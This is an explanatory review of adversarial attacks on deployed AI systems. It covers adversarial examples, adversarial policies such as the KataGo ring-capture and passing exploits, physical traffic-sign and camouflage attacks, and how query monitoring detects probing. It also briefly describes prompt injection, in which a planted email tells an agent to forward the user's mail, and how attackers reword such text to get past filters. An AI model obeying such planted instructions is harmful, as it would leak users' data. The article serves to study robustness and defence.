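# Adversarial exploitation of deployed autonomous AI systems

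## What a deployed autonomous system is and how it can be attacked

An autonomous AI system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out without a person approving each one. Examples include cars that keep their own lane and speed, drones, warehouse robots, and software agents that browse the web or answer email for a user. In adversarial exploitation, an outsider deliberately creates a situation in which such a system fails. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists work from 2004 on fooling the simple classifiers in spam filters. About a decade later, researchers found that neural networks have the same weakness. In a well-known later demonstration, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues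 (2022) trained a program to play the board game Go that loses to amateurs but beats the strongest Go program then publicly available.

### The loop, and what release changes

All these systems run the same loop, in which a rule picks an action based on an observation, the action changes the surroundings, and the system receives a new observation. The rule is called the policy, and in most current systems it is a trained neural network. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. They add that a real system rarely has access to the full state and has to work from partial observations. An attacker who can influence those observations can steer the system's actions without tampering with its software.

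A driver-assistance system, for example, records the road with cameras and, in many cars, radar. A perception module identifies lanes, vehicles and signs; a localization module works out where the car is; a planning module chooses a path; and a control module turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues describe this division in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), and note that some vehicles instead use a single network that maps sensor data directly to control commands. Reading traffic signs is a small but very common perception task. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues found direct evidence of sign-reading cameras in at least 13 of the 15 leading US car brands of 2023.

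A software agent runs the loop in text. The program sends a prompt to a language model and reads the reply to find which tool to call, such as a browser, a code interpreter, or a mail account. It then calls the tool and adds the result to the next prompt. For an agent that answers a user's email, the inbox provides input, as a camera does for a car, and the send function carries out actions, as the steering wheel does.

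After an AI system is released, its weights, which are the numbers that training sets inside the network, mostly stay fixed from one update to the next. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) points out that in safety-critical work developers normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. But freezing also helps attackers, as the paper describes mathematically. When one player in a two-player game stops adapting, the other can treat it as part of the environment and faces an ordinary optimisation problem, which it can solve by trial and error. Freezing does help protect a model from poisoning, which means corrupting it through its training. The real-world cases of poisoning that Vassilev and colleagues list all involved systems that kept learning after release, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which lasted less than a day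 on Twitter in 2016.

A released system also exists in many identical copies. Someone who buys one self-driving car can study the software that runs in every car of the same model and version, and an attack that works on one may work on thousands of others. Strangers can also interact with the system, but only in certain ways. Gleave and colleagues observe that pedestrians and other drivers can change what a self-driving car's camera records by moving, but they cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. An email agent is more exposed, because anyone who knows its address can send it any text.

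### Small changes to an input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. The standard definition is an optimisation problem. Write f for the model, x for the original input, y for its correct label, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the right answer. The attacker looks for the change d that solves:

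maximise L(f(x + d), y), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ e

Here ‖d‖ is the size of the change and e is the limit on it. If e is small, a person still sees a stop sign in the altered picture. If size is measured by the "max norm", e limits the change to each pixel; other measures limit the total change.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows why a small e can be enough, even in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and decides by whether the total is above or below a threshold. Suppose the classifier has n = 10,000 inputs (a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels), every weight has size m = 0.01, some positive and some negative, and the attacker can change each input by at most e = 0.01. The attacker raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one. Each change adds 0.01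 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the total, so together they raise it by e × m × n = 1.0.

If the changes instead go up and down at random, most of them cancel. The typical sum of n random steps grows only with the square root of n, so the score moves by about 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundred times less than when every change pushes it the same way. The gap widens as inputs contain more values, which is why a model can pass every test with ordinary sensor noise and still fail on a pattern that someone has searched for.

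Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that their designers keep them close to linear because such networks are easier to train. Changes that they computed on this assumption made one network misread 89.4% of a set of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. (People could see those changes and could still read the digits without difficulty.)

Researchers dispute how much linearity explains. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020), which reviews the competing accounts, notes that linear classifiers are not always vulnerable, which is hard to explain if linearity is the cause. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues that adversarial examples exist when the classifier's boundary lies close to the data, regardless of the number of inputs. The worked case supports this, since a shift of 1.0 flips the answer only if the original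 score was within 1.0 of the threshold. If stop signs typically score 5 above it, the same attack does nothing. Another account holds that models learn non-robust features, which are patterns that do separate the categories but that small changes can overturn. Researchers have trained a classifier on adversarial examples alone. The contrast between aligned and random changes holds whichever account is right.

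### Moves within the rules

An attacker who cannot edit a system's inputs directly, such as a pedestrian, can still change what the system observes by moving differently. An adversarial policy is a way of behaving, allowed by the rules of a shared environment, that makes a particular victim (the system under attack) fail. In one simulated contest that Gleave and colleagues studied, a humanoid robot tries to run past another. An opponent trained against a runner whose policy was held fixed won 86% of rounds without ever standing up, while a normal blocker won 47%. When the researchers hid the opponent's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of rounds. The opponent therefore won mainly by affecting what the runner observed, and hardly at all by physically blocking it.

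Exploitability measures this kind of weakness as how much more the best possible opponent gains against a fixed policy than against perfect play. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) writes it as v* − v(π, b(π)), where v* is the result that perfect play guarantees and b(π) is the best response to the policy π. In rock-paper-scissors, exploitability is zero for a player who picks at random and as high as possible for one who always plays rock, since an opponent can win every round by playing paper. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) computes exploitability exactly by solving for the worst-case opponent. Go has too many positions for this, roughly 10^170, so a successful adversarial policy gives only a lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

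Exploitability has limits as a measure. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, and they suggest also considering how much training an attacker needs to find the losing line. The concept also fits driving less well than board games. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, perfect play has an exploitability of zero. Driving is largely cooperative, and Gleave and colleagues remark that even the best policy may be exploitable in that setting. For example, any pedestrian can stop a car that always brakes for pedestrians, but the car should still brake.

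### What the attacker knows and wants

Attacks differ a great deal in how much access they require.

| Access | What the attacker has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's internals, including its weights | Someone downloads the openly published language model on which an email agent runs. |
| Gray-box | The ability to run the model on any input, without seeing its internals | Someone sends chosen pictures to a sign-recognition service and records the answers. |
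| Black-box | Only what an ordinary user or bystander sees | Someone stands at the roadside and watches whether passing cars slow down. |

Papers define "black-box" and "gray-box" differently, so readers of the originals should check which definition applies. The table uses "gray-box" as in the Go study, where Wang and colleagues could run the victim's network on any position but could not read its weights. Under Vassilev and colleagues' definitions, a black-box attacker may also query the model, and a gray-box attacker has partial knowledge of it, such as its architecture but not its parameters.

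An attacker with little access to a model can try to gain more through model extraction, which means copying the model's parameters or behaviour by sending it inputs and recording its outputs. For example, a customer of the sign-recognition service might train a private copy on the service's answers. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and developers also use it for ordinary purposes. Attackers often extract a model so that they can use the copy to carry out attacks that need inside knowledge of the original.

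An attacker can also skip the copying and develop the attack on a surrogate model, a stand-in that the attacker owns. An attack transfers when it succeeds on a system other than the one it was developed against. Wang and colleagues prepared altered traffic signs using public models, then tested them on commercial cars whose software they could not inspect. One possible reason attacks transfer, based on the linear argument, is that models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a change aligned with one model's weights is roughly aligned with another's. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on digits. When a deep network and a simple near-linear classifier both got an altered digit wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For a classifier of a very different design, the figure was 54.3%, far above the roughly 11% expected from guessing uniformly among the nine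 wrong digits.

The NIST vocabulary also sorts attacks by goal. An availability breakdown keeps users from getting timely service, an integrity violation makes the system do the wrong thing, and a privacy compromise leaks restricted information. Vassilev and colleagues class model extraction as a privacy compromise. Adversarial examples are their main case of "evasion", an integrity violation in which the attacker alters inputs after the system is released. The counterpart for language models is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in what the model reads and the model treats it as an instruction. For example, an incoming email might tell an agent to forward the user's other messages to a stranger. Defences against all these attacks need testing with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. If the agent's developer blocks one suspicious phrase, an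 adaptive attacker rewrites the email to avoid it.

### Fooling the model and fooling the system

An attack succeeds at the model level when it makes one model err, and at the system level when it makes the whole vehicle, robot or agent do the wrong thing, which Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues define as violating its functional or safety requirements. Success rates at the two levels can differ widely.

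Wang and colleagues found that commercial traffic-sign recognition systems commonly remember a detected sign until the car has passed it. To hide a sign, an attacker therefore has to fool the camera at every moment when it could be detected. Suppose there are 20 such moments, the attack works at each with probability 0.9, and the moments are independent (a simplification). The sign stays hidden with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. The same memory helps an attacker who displays a fake sign, because one detection is enough. If that attack works with probability 0.1 at each moment, it succeeds overall with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. When the researchers rescored published hiding attacks to account for the memory, some that had success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

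*SoK* (2022), a survey of security research on AI in autonomous driving, reports that only 25.4% of existing studies evaluated the system level. Among studies of camera object detection, the figure was 7.4%. Memory and other safeguards do not always help the defender. *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) stresses that perception feeds planning and control with little human oversight, so an error can grow on its way through the system. If an email agent adopts a planted instruction, the model has erred, but the system fails only if the agent also has permission to forward mail and nothing stops the message from going out.

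### Three views of the threat

Wang and colleagues chose to attack a superhuman Go program because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They concluded from the result that a broad range of other systems would also prove vulnerable. On this view, strong systems stay exploitable, and more capability alone will not help.

Others think that deployed systems are harder to attack than game-playing ones. The Go attackers could run the victim's network as often as they liked, and every stone they placed registered exactly as intended. An attacker on a road has neither advantage. Still others accept that the weaknesses exist but doubt that they matter much, because people who want to do harm prefer easier methods, such as a stolen password or a crude disguise.

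Much of this disagreement is about facts. If outsiders can learn enough about a system through its ordinary interface, they regain the advantage the Go attackers had. If altered signs fool real sensors only under narrow conditions, or if later stages usually catch a perception error before the car acts on it, deployment does protect the system. Agents built on language models may need a separate answer, because planted text can reach the model exactly as the attacker wrote it, without passing through a camera. We would have to learn what attackers actually choose from incident records. The value of finding a weakness early depends on whether a fix removes the weakness or only blocks the one attack that revealed it.

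## The view that strong systems stay exploitable, and the Go experiments behind it

A system can perform very well on average and still fail completely in particular situations. Adam Gleave, Tony Wang and their co-authors argue that even very capable systems will keep weaknesses that ordinary testing misses, because good average performance does not bring good worst-case performance. Their evidence comes from simulated robots and Go.

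The victims in both cases learned by self-play, in which a program plays a huge number of games against copies of itself and shifts towards whatever wins. In theory, such programs should be robust, because idealised self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, this amounts to perfect play. Real training is not guaranteed to reach that equilibrium. A program learns mostly about positions that arise in its own games, and a copy with the same blind spot will not exploit a mistake that both of them make.

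### Robots that lose to an opponent on the floor

Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against simulated robots that another team had already trained. The adversaries trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the 680 to 1,360 million used for the robots. They could observe what the robots did but could not read their weights. Besides the blocking contest described earlier, the researchers tested a penalty shoot-out, in which the adversary again won without standing up, and a form of sumo wrestling.

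To test whether any odd behavior would beat these victims, the researchers ran them against one opponent that moved at random and another that lay limp. These opponents won less than 1% of rounds in the blocking contest and in sumo, which suggests that the attack needed particular postures that training had to find. The shoot-out gives weaker evidence, because the random and limp opponents won as often as 30% to 50% of the time.

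The runner that could not see its opponent did well against the adversary but worse in normal play. An ordinary blocker beat it in 78% of rounds, compared with 47% for the runner that could see. The adversary was therefore exploiting information that helps against ordinary opponents. The researchers also recorded the activity inside the victims' networks and fitted a statistical model to the patterns that a normal opponent produces. Under that model, the adversary's patterns were the least likely, slightly less likely than those from random movement.

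The sumo results were mixed. A wrestler that falls over loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead of lying down. One victim fell over in 88% of rounds while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of rounds, less than ordinary opponents did. When the researchers replaced the humanoids with four-legged robots, the adversary did much worse. They attribute this to the adversary controlling fewer values in the victim's observations (15 instead of 24), although a four-legged robot is probably also harder to topple. However, *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that policies stay vulnerable to such opponents even when they receive few values and observe the full state of the environment.

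But none of these robots was especially good at its game, so one could reasonably argue that a much better player would not lose to an opponent lying on the ground.

### Choosing a superhuman target

Wang and colleagues designed their Go study to answer that reply. They attacked KataGo, a free program by David Wu that Go enthusiasts and professionals have used for practice and analysis since 2019. As far as they know, nobody had previously exploited either of the weaknesses they found.

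To choose a move, KataGo first uses a neural network to give every legal move a probability and estimate the chance of winning from the current position. It then searches by playing out possible continuations, evaluating the positions they lead to, and favouring moves that keep leading to good ones. Each continuation counts as one "visit", and more visits make KataGo stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that it plays like a weak professional without search and surpasses the best humans at around 128 visits per move.

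There were two reasons to expect KataGo to be a hard target. Go is a contest, so a program that beats every known opponent ought to be hard to beat in general, and search gives the program a chance to catch its network's errors before it moves. KataGo was known to have some weak spots, because nobody can compute perfect play in a game as large as Go, but it was unclear whether an attacker could find one with a reasonable amount of computation. "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" therefore measures the computation the adversary used as well as its win rate, since anyone could beat KataGo by training a copy of it for longer without revealing any hidden weakness.

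### Training against a frozen opponent

The adversary learned in much the same way as KataGo, except that it played against a frozen KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own turns, since learning from KataGo's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo. It started from random weights because the attackers assumed that they could not read KataGo's. Its network was small and used about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's network needed to evaluate a position.

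The adversary would have learned very little if it had lost every game, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo, which the project publishes. They moved it to a stronger version each time it began to win. Once it could beat the strongest network, they gradually increased the amount of search that network used.

The other change was to how the adversary planned its moves. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies with its own network because the opponent is a copy. Those predictions would be wrong against KataGo. For example, a search that assumed good replies would reject a trap that works only if the opponent ignores it for several moves, but the trap is worth setting if KataGo's network gives a high probability to playing elsewhere. So whenever the adversary's search reached a position with KataGo to move, it ran KataGo's network to get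 the reply. This step is why the attack needed gray-box access.

These predictions were still imperfect, because KataGo's network is weaker without search. An exact prediction would require running KataGo's whole search for each one. For an adversary with 600 visits and a victim with 4,096, that is about 600 × 4,096, or 2.5 million, visits for a single move. The main results come from the version that used only the network's predictions. The adversary usually won even though it was planning against a weaker opponent than the one it faced.

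### The passing trick

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, the opponent removes the whole group from the board. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who controls more of the board wins.

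When people finish a game of Go, they agree on which stones are "dead", meaning their owner could not save them if play went on, and remove those stones before scoring. Computer programs often use a rule that needs no such agreement, under which an empty area belongs to a player only if it touches stones of that player's colour and no others.

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained used this rule. It secured one corner, let KataGo take nearly everything else, and left a few stones scattered in KataGo's area. A person would call those stones dead, and KataGo could have captured them by playing on. Instead KataGo passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. The corner counted for the adversary, but KataGo's area counted for nobody because it touched stones of both colours.

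This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and its lead at 134.5 points on average, but it lost by an average of 86 points.

Some Go players did not consider this a real defeat because KataGo would have won under human scoring. One version of the objection is that KataGo played as a person would but the researchers judged it by different rules. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost at the game it was trained and set up to play. They say they had turned off its optional features for human-style play, and that the scoring they used was at least as common in its training as any other configuration.

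That reply addresses the charge that the rules were switched, but the passing trick is still weak evidence about superhuman play. It stopped working once KataGo had as few as 32 visits per move. The researchers also blocked it completely with a simple rule that barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. With that rule in place, the adversary lost all 1,000 games. The researchers then repeated the whole attack on the patched program.

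### Capturing a ring

The second adversary won by capturing stones. It first placed a small group that looked dead by normal standards. KataGo surrounded the group with stones that joined into a closed ring. The adversary then slowly surrounded the ring from the outside and captured it when it ran out of liberties. The ring was usually so large that losing it decided the game.

In one game that the team's Go expert analysed in detail, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The encirclement took more than a hundred moves, and until move 189 KataGo could still have rescued the ring with straightforward moves. The expert judged that someone who had played for only a few months might have found them. In a typical game, KataGo's estimate stayed above 99% for most of the play and dropped sharply only when it was too late, often one move before the capture.

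David Wu hypothesizes that a superhuman program misses this because its network counts a group's liberties by passing information along the connected stones. In a ring, that information comes back to where it started. The network does not detect this, so it counts the same liberties several times and rates the ring as very safe. Closed rings are rare in normal games, so self-play did little to correct the error.

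Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring shape matters by comparing pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones. The change broke the ring but did not affect the best move, which player was ahead or the safety of each group. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently. Inside the network, the difference was concentrated in a few of the 256 channels at one late layer. The adversary won only on boards of at least 12 by 12, the sizes on which it made rings. These results are good evidence that the ring causes the misjudgement, but they do not establish that double counting is the reason.

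The ring also answers the objection about scoring, because capturing a group that has no liberties is a basic rule of Go. The captured points go to the capturing player whether people or programs count the score.

### How often it won, and at what cost

The ring adversary used 600 visits per move in all the matches below. "Patched" means that KataGo had the rule against early passing.

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
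|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

These rates give lower bounds on exploitability. If the players take each colour equally often, perfect play wins at least half the games. A win rate of 97.3% therefore puts KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits at about 47 percentage points or more. The maximum is 50, which a program that resigned every game would score. The games were also not close. In the sample games at 4,096 visits on the project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary wins by up to 133.5 points and loses by up to 231.5. It gives away most of the board while trying to capture the ring, so it loses heavily if the capture fails.

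The figure for ten million visits is less precise because it comes from 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. To finish the games, the researchers also had to split the search across 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to weaken play for a given number of visits. Still, search on this scale takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, which makes it an impractical defence for most users.

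The adversary's falling win rates suggest that search helps KataGo, but some of the decline may have occurred because the attack was not tuned for a stronger victim. The adversary had trained against KataGo with at most 131,072 visits, and it predicted KataGo's moves as if KataGo used no search. To separate the two explanations, the researchers took ten positions that KataGo had misplayed with 1,600 visits against an older adversary, and gave it more search in each. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them, so search does fix real errors.

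The fully trained adversary had learned to set deeper traps. When KataGo used heavy search, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after its last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 moves when it used less search. The researchers also took five positions from games KataGo had lost at one million visits and had it search each with a billion visits, and it chose a losing move in all five.

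Training the ring adversary took about 2,223 days of computing on a single V100, a type of data-centre processor. That is about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, which took at least 15,881 days on the same measure. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% as much computing as KataGo, won 94% of games against patched KataGo playing with 4,096 visits. Training such an adversary is still far beyond most hobbyists.

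The adversary also succeeded late in training, struggling against opponents that used search until nearly 500 million of its 545 million steps. A tester who had stopped at 400 million might well have reported that a moderate amount of search makes KataGo safe. A failed attack like this is weak evidence of robustness, since the attack may only need more training.

### Why it matters that novices beat the adversary

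Tony Wang, a novice at Go, played the ring adversary twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He also played the passing adversary twice and won by more than 250 points each time, according to *Human games*, another page of the project's website. The team also put the ring adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank.

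In these results, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, a novice beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. This cycle is non-transitive, meaning that the players cannot be ranked so that higher-ranked players beat lower-ranked ones. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of a non-transitive game. The cycle is unexpected because Go looks transitive, and some theorists have argued that games like it become more transitive as players improve.

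The Elo system, which gives each player a single number for strength, shows how badly the ranking fails. It predicts that a player rated D points above an opponent wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A novice comfortably beat the adversary, even though the adversary's record against KataGo implies a rating above 5,100. It won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, which corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points, and Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo's rating at about 4,500 with only 512 visits. The top human player at the time was rated 3,845 and would be expected to beat an opponent rated above 5,100 in fewer than one game in a thousand.

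The adversary's losses to amateurs strengthen the case because they show that it plays poorly in general, so it must be beating KataGo through something specific to KataGo. If it had beaten everyone, the simplest explanation would be that the researchers had built a better Go program, and KataGo's defeat would be ordinary progress. The adversary did predict its human opponents' moves as if they were KataGo's, which might partly explain the losses. But the researchers doubt that an accurate model of people would have helped much, because their adversaries often did badly even against other versions of KataGo.

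A very early KataGo network, far weaker than the final one, often survived the attack that beat the strongest network. The expert's study of sample games, from a stage when the adversary was attacking large groups of any shape, suggests that the early network survived because it made many unnecessary defensive moves, much as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. It did not seem to understand the danger any better. The stronger network had stopped making these moves, which helps it win more games against normal opponents but made it more vulnerable to this adversary.

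A developer who ranks systems by their results against each other would not notice such a weakness. For the same reason, Gleave and colleagues had already urged caution with training methods, including self-play, that assume a game is transitive.

### What transferred to other programs

Wang and colleagues next tried the attack on Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs, and the results depended on what they carried over from the original attack.

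With no further training, the adversary itself won only 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Any wins are surprising for a player of beginner's strength, because the best humans almost never beat either program, but an attack that fails more than nine times in ten is not reliable. The adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponent, so replies that KataGo would not have made repeatedly disrupted its plans.

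The idea behind the attack transferred much better. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's game records and then played the ring strategy without a computer's help. On a public server, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot there, a customised KataGo run by other people. *Human games* reports that he captured the ring even in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

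Pelrine also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. These few games were all played by one skilled player who had helped discover the weakness, but other people have since repeated the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

The contrast makes sense if the programs share a weakness but play differently. The adversary had learned when KataGo would ignore a threat, and that timing was wrong for Leela Zero. Pelrine understood the strategy and could adjust when his opponent played unexpectedly. So the adversary's low transfer rates understate how widespread the weakness is, and a test that only replays an existing attack on a new system could miss it.

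Finding the ring attack took about a million training games and the ability to run KataGo's network on any position, but using it required neither. Wang and colleagues suggest that someone could develop an attack on an openly published system and then use it on a closed one. This requires the two systems to share a weakness, and it is easiest when a person can understand the attack. Many attacks may be harder to learn from. For example, a person could probably learn little of use from the contorted postures that defeated the simulated runner.

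### From Go to other systems

The wider argument is that most systems in use should be easier to exploit than KataGo. KataGo was far above human level, had trained against opponents throughout, and checked its moves by searching, yet it had a weakness that a person could exploit. Most systems in use are less capable at their tasks than KataGo is at Go, and many never trained against an opponent.

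The weak step in this argument is the assumption that KataGo was a hard target. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The programs that lost to the ring attack have much in common, so their five or six defeats are not independent evidence. Go also gave the attackers advantages that they would lack on a road. The researchers conclude that improvements in capabilities "do not always translate into adequate robustness", which is a weaker claim than saying that capability doesn't help.

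Timbers and colleagues, whose measure of exploitability appears above, separately reached a similar result by training opponents against a reproduction of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo adapted. Their method also used the victim's policy during search. Wang and colleagues report that the trained opponent won 90% of games when the victim played without search and 65% when the victim had 800 visits per move. The victim's strength is uncertain because the program is proprietary and had never played a person. Wang and colleagues estimate that it was somewhere between the level of the top 300 or so human players and slightly superhuman. The result confirms that KataGo is not a special case, but AlphaZero is too similar to KataGo for the result to show much about other kinds of systems.

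Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, ran a more distant test on the card game Legends of Code and Magic, which was built for AI competitions and in which players cannot see each other's hands. ByteRL, which won the 2022 competition, plays without search. Haluška and Schmid had trained an opponent that beat it about 90% of the time, and Rubin repeated their attack with a win rate of 90.1%.

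Rubin then ran the attack on a new program that uses search. In ordinary matches, one version won 50.5% of games against ByteRL, so the two are about equal by the usual comparison. The opponent trained to exploit that version won only 61.9% of games. Two programs of about the same strength can thus differ by 28 percentage points against an attacker, which is the gap between average and worst-case performance that Gleave, Wang and their co-authors describe.

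Part of the difference may come from the set-up, because the searching program had access to the contents of its opponent's deck during the attack but not in the ordinary matches. The figures are also lower bounds, since a better attacker might do more damage to either program.

As in Go, search reduced the losses but did not prevent them, and more search did not always help. Rubin's program handles the hidden cards by sampling possible arrangements and averaging the results. When it sampled 64 arrangements instead of 16, the trained opponent's win rate rose to 69.3%.

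## The view that deployment makes attacks harder than they were in games

People who study attacks on cars, drones and security filters have long objected that real attackers rarely have the access and control that the Go researchers had. If they are right, we can learn little from the Go result about systems in use.

### Signs seen from a moving car

By 2017, researchers had shown that a printed adversarial example could still fool a classifier when photographed. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, pointed out that each image had been photographed once, from a short distance. A car approaching a stop sign records it from many distances and angles, so the pattern of pixels keeps changing. An alteration that works close up may be too fine for the camera to resolve from further away.

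Researchers photographed small printed signs and ran a detector, a program that finds and labels objects in a picture. At half a metre, it recognised 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by one method. At 1.5 metres, the figures were 28% and 27%, so the alteration made almost no difference. Another method, aimed at a sign classifier, did more damage at 1.5 metres than at half a metre. But each alteration worked best at a particular distance, and the argument that deployment makes attacks harder depends only on that. The researchers also drove towards altered signs fixed to a real stop sign. In one case the detector took the sign for a sports ball in two frames and read it correctly in the rest. They concluded that a car could cope by taking a majority vote over recent frames.

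The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the one in the paper's title. The researchers computed each alteration from a single photograph and did not try to make it work from several distances. They left open whether someone could build a pattern that works under most viewing conditions. Their detector was also poor, finding only 30% of the unaltered signs in the original photographs.

Another team soon made altered stop signs that a classifier misread from various distances and angles. In reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) reported that two common detectors, run on that team's videos, found the altered signs about as well as real ones. The classifier had received images already cropped to the sign and resized, which removes much of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to find the sign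 itself, and it places its box imprecisely, so an attack must also work when the box is misplaced. The paper did not claim that detectors were immune. Two months later, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) reported physical signs that fooled detectors in suitable conditions, though only with large, visible changes.

### Hiding a vehicle from military AI

RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, examined the same question for the US Department of Defense. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) imagined one side using AI to search aerial video, radar images and intercepted speech for a valuable target the other side wants to hide.

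For the video case, Zhang and colleagues filmed a Jeep from a drone, with and without printed patterns designed to disrupt three detection models. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the models. Digital versions of the patterns cut detection rates to nearly zero. The printed versions interfered with detection at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve them. They estimate that a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at realistic surveillance distances.

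They add that even a pattern that worked in 99% of frames would fail once every 3.3 seconds in video at 30 frames per second, often enough for software to track the vehicle. This calculation assumes that failures in successive frames are independent. Lu and colleagues had observed that ordinary detection errors are quite random, while the effects of an attack are quite consistent. A pattern that works from one angle will probably still work in the next frame, so the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer at a time.

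In the radar case, simulated reflectors on vehicles lowered a model's score for finding and identifying the vehicles from 57% to 32%, but retraining brought it back to 56%. In the speech case, a sophisticated attack reduced a program's accuracy at identifying speakers from 82% to 70%, while two crude ways of degrading the recording reduced accuracy to 56% and 32%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the sophisticated attack was built for transcription programs. Zhang and colleagues note that newer attacks on speaker recognition work through the air and could be approaching practical use.

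They conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the department than academic research implies. These attacks require a lot of knowledge, and cheaper methods often work better. Combining sensors reduces the risk further, since a pattern printed to fool a camera does not work on radar. The study did not cover decoys or attackers who have already broken into the defender's network. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) still cites it for the point that academic attacks may fail in real situations.

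### Probing that a defender can see

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues make the broadest case for this view in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024). They argue that published attacks commonly assume free, unlimited and unmonitored queries to a model with no other protection. Two of them, Kevin Eykholt and Amir Rahmati, had built such attacks themselves, helping to make the altered stop signs that Lu's team tested.

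Their main example is a published attack on a hospital system that flags improper access to patient records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who knows the detector's internals and, in one version, has seen 30% of a week's access log, or about 24,700 requests. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of 140 requests from their own work. Someone with the access the attack requires would probably be on the technical staff and able to bypass the detector altogether.

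Eykholt and colleagues also measured how easy probing is to detect. Against a small image classifier, an attack that used only the model's outputs needed about 63 queries on average, many of them nearly identical. Simple monitors that looked for similar queries caught 66% to 92% of such attacks, depending on the monitor and the model. Attackers who expect monitoring can adapt, but then need more queries.

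### Three systems compared

| | Go program (KataGo) | Road vehicle | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a copy | Anyone can download it | Anyone can buy the car, but its software is usually closed | Some agents run on downloadable models, others only as a service |
| Private trials | Limited only by computing | Unlimited on a surrogate model, slow on a real car | Unlimited on a downloaded model, open to monitoring on a service |
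| Does the victim change? | Fixed during the attack | Fixed between updates | Fixed between updates, which may be frequent |
| Noise in what it sees | None | Distance, angle, light, weather | None in the text, but the attacker may not know what else the agent is reading |
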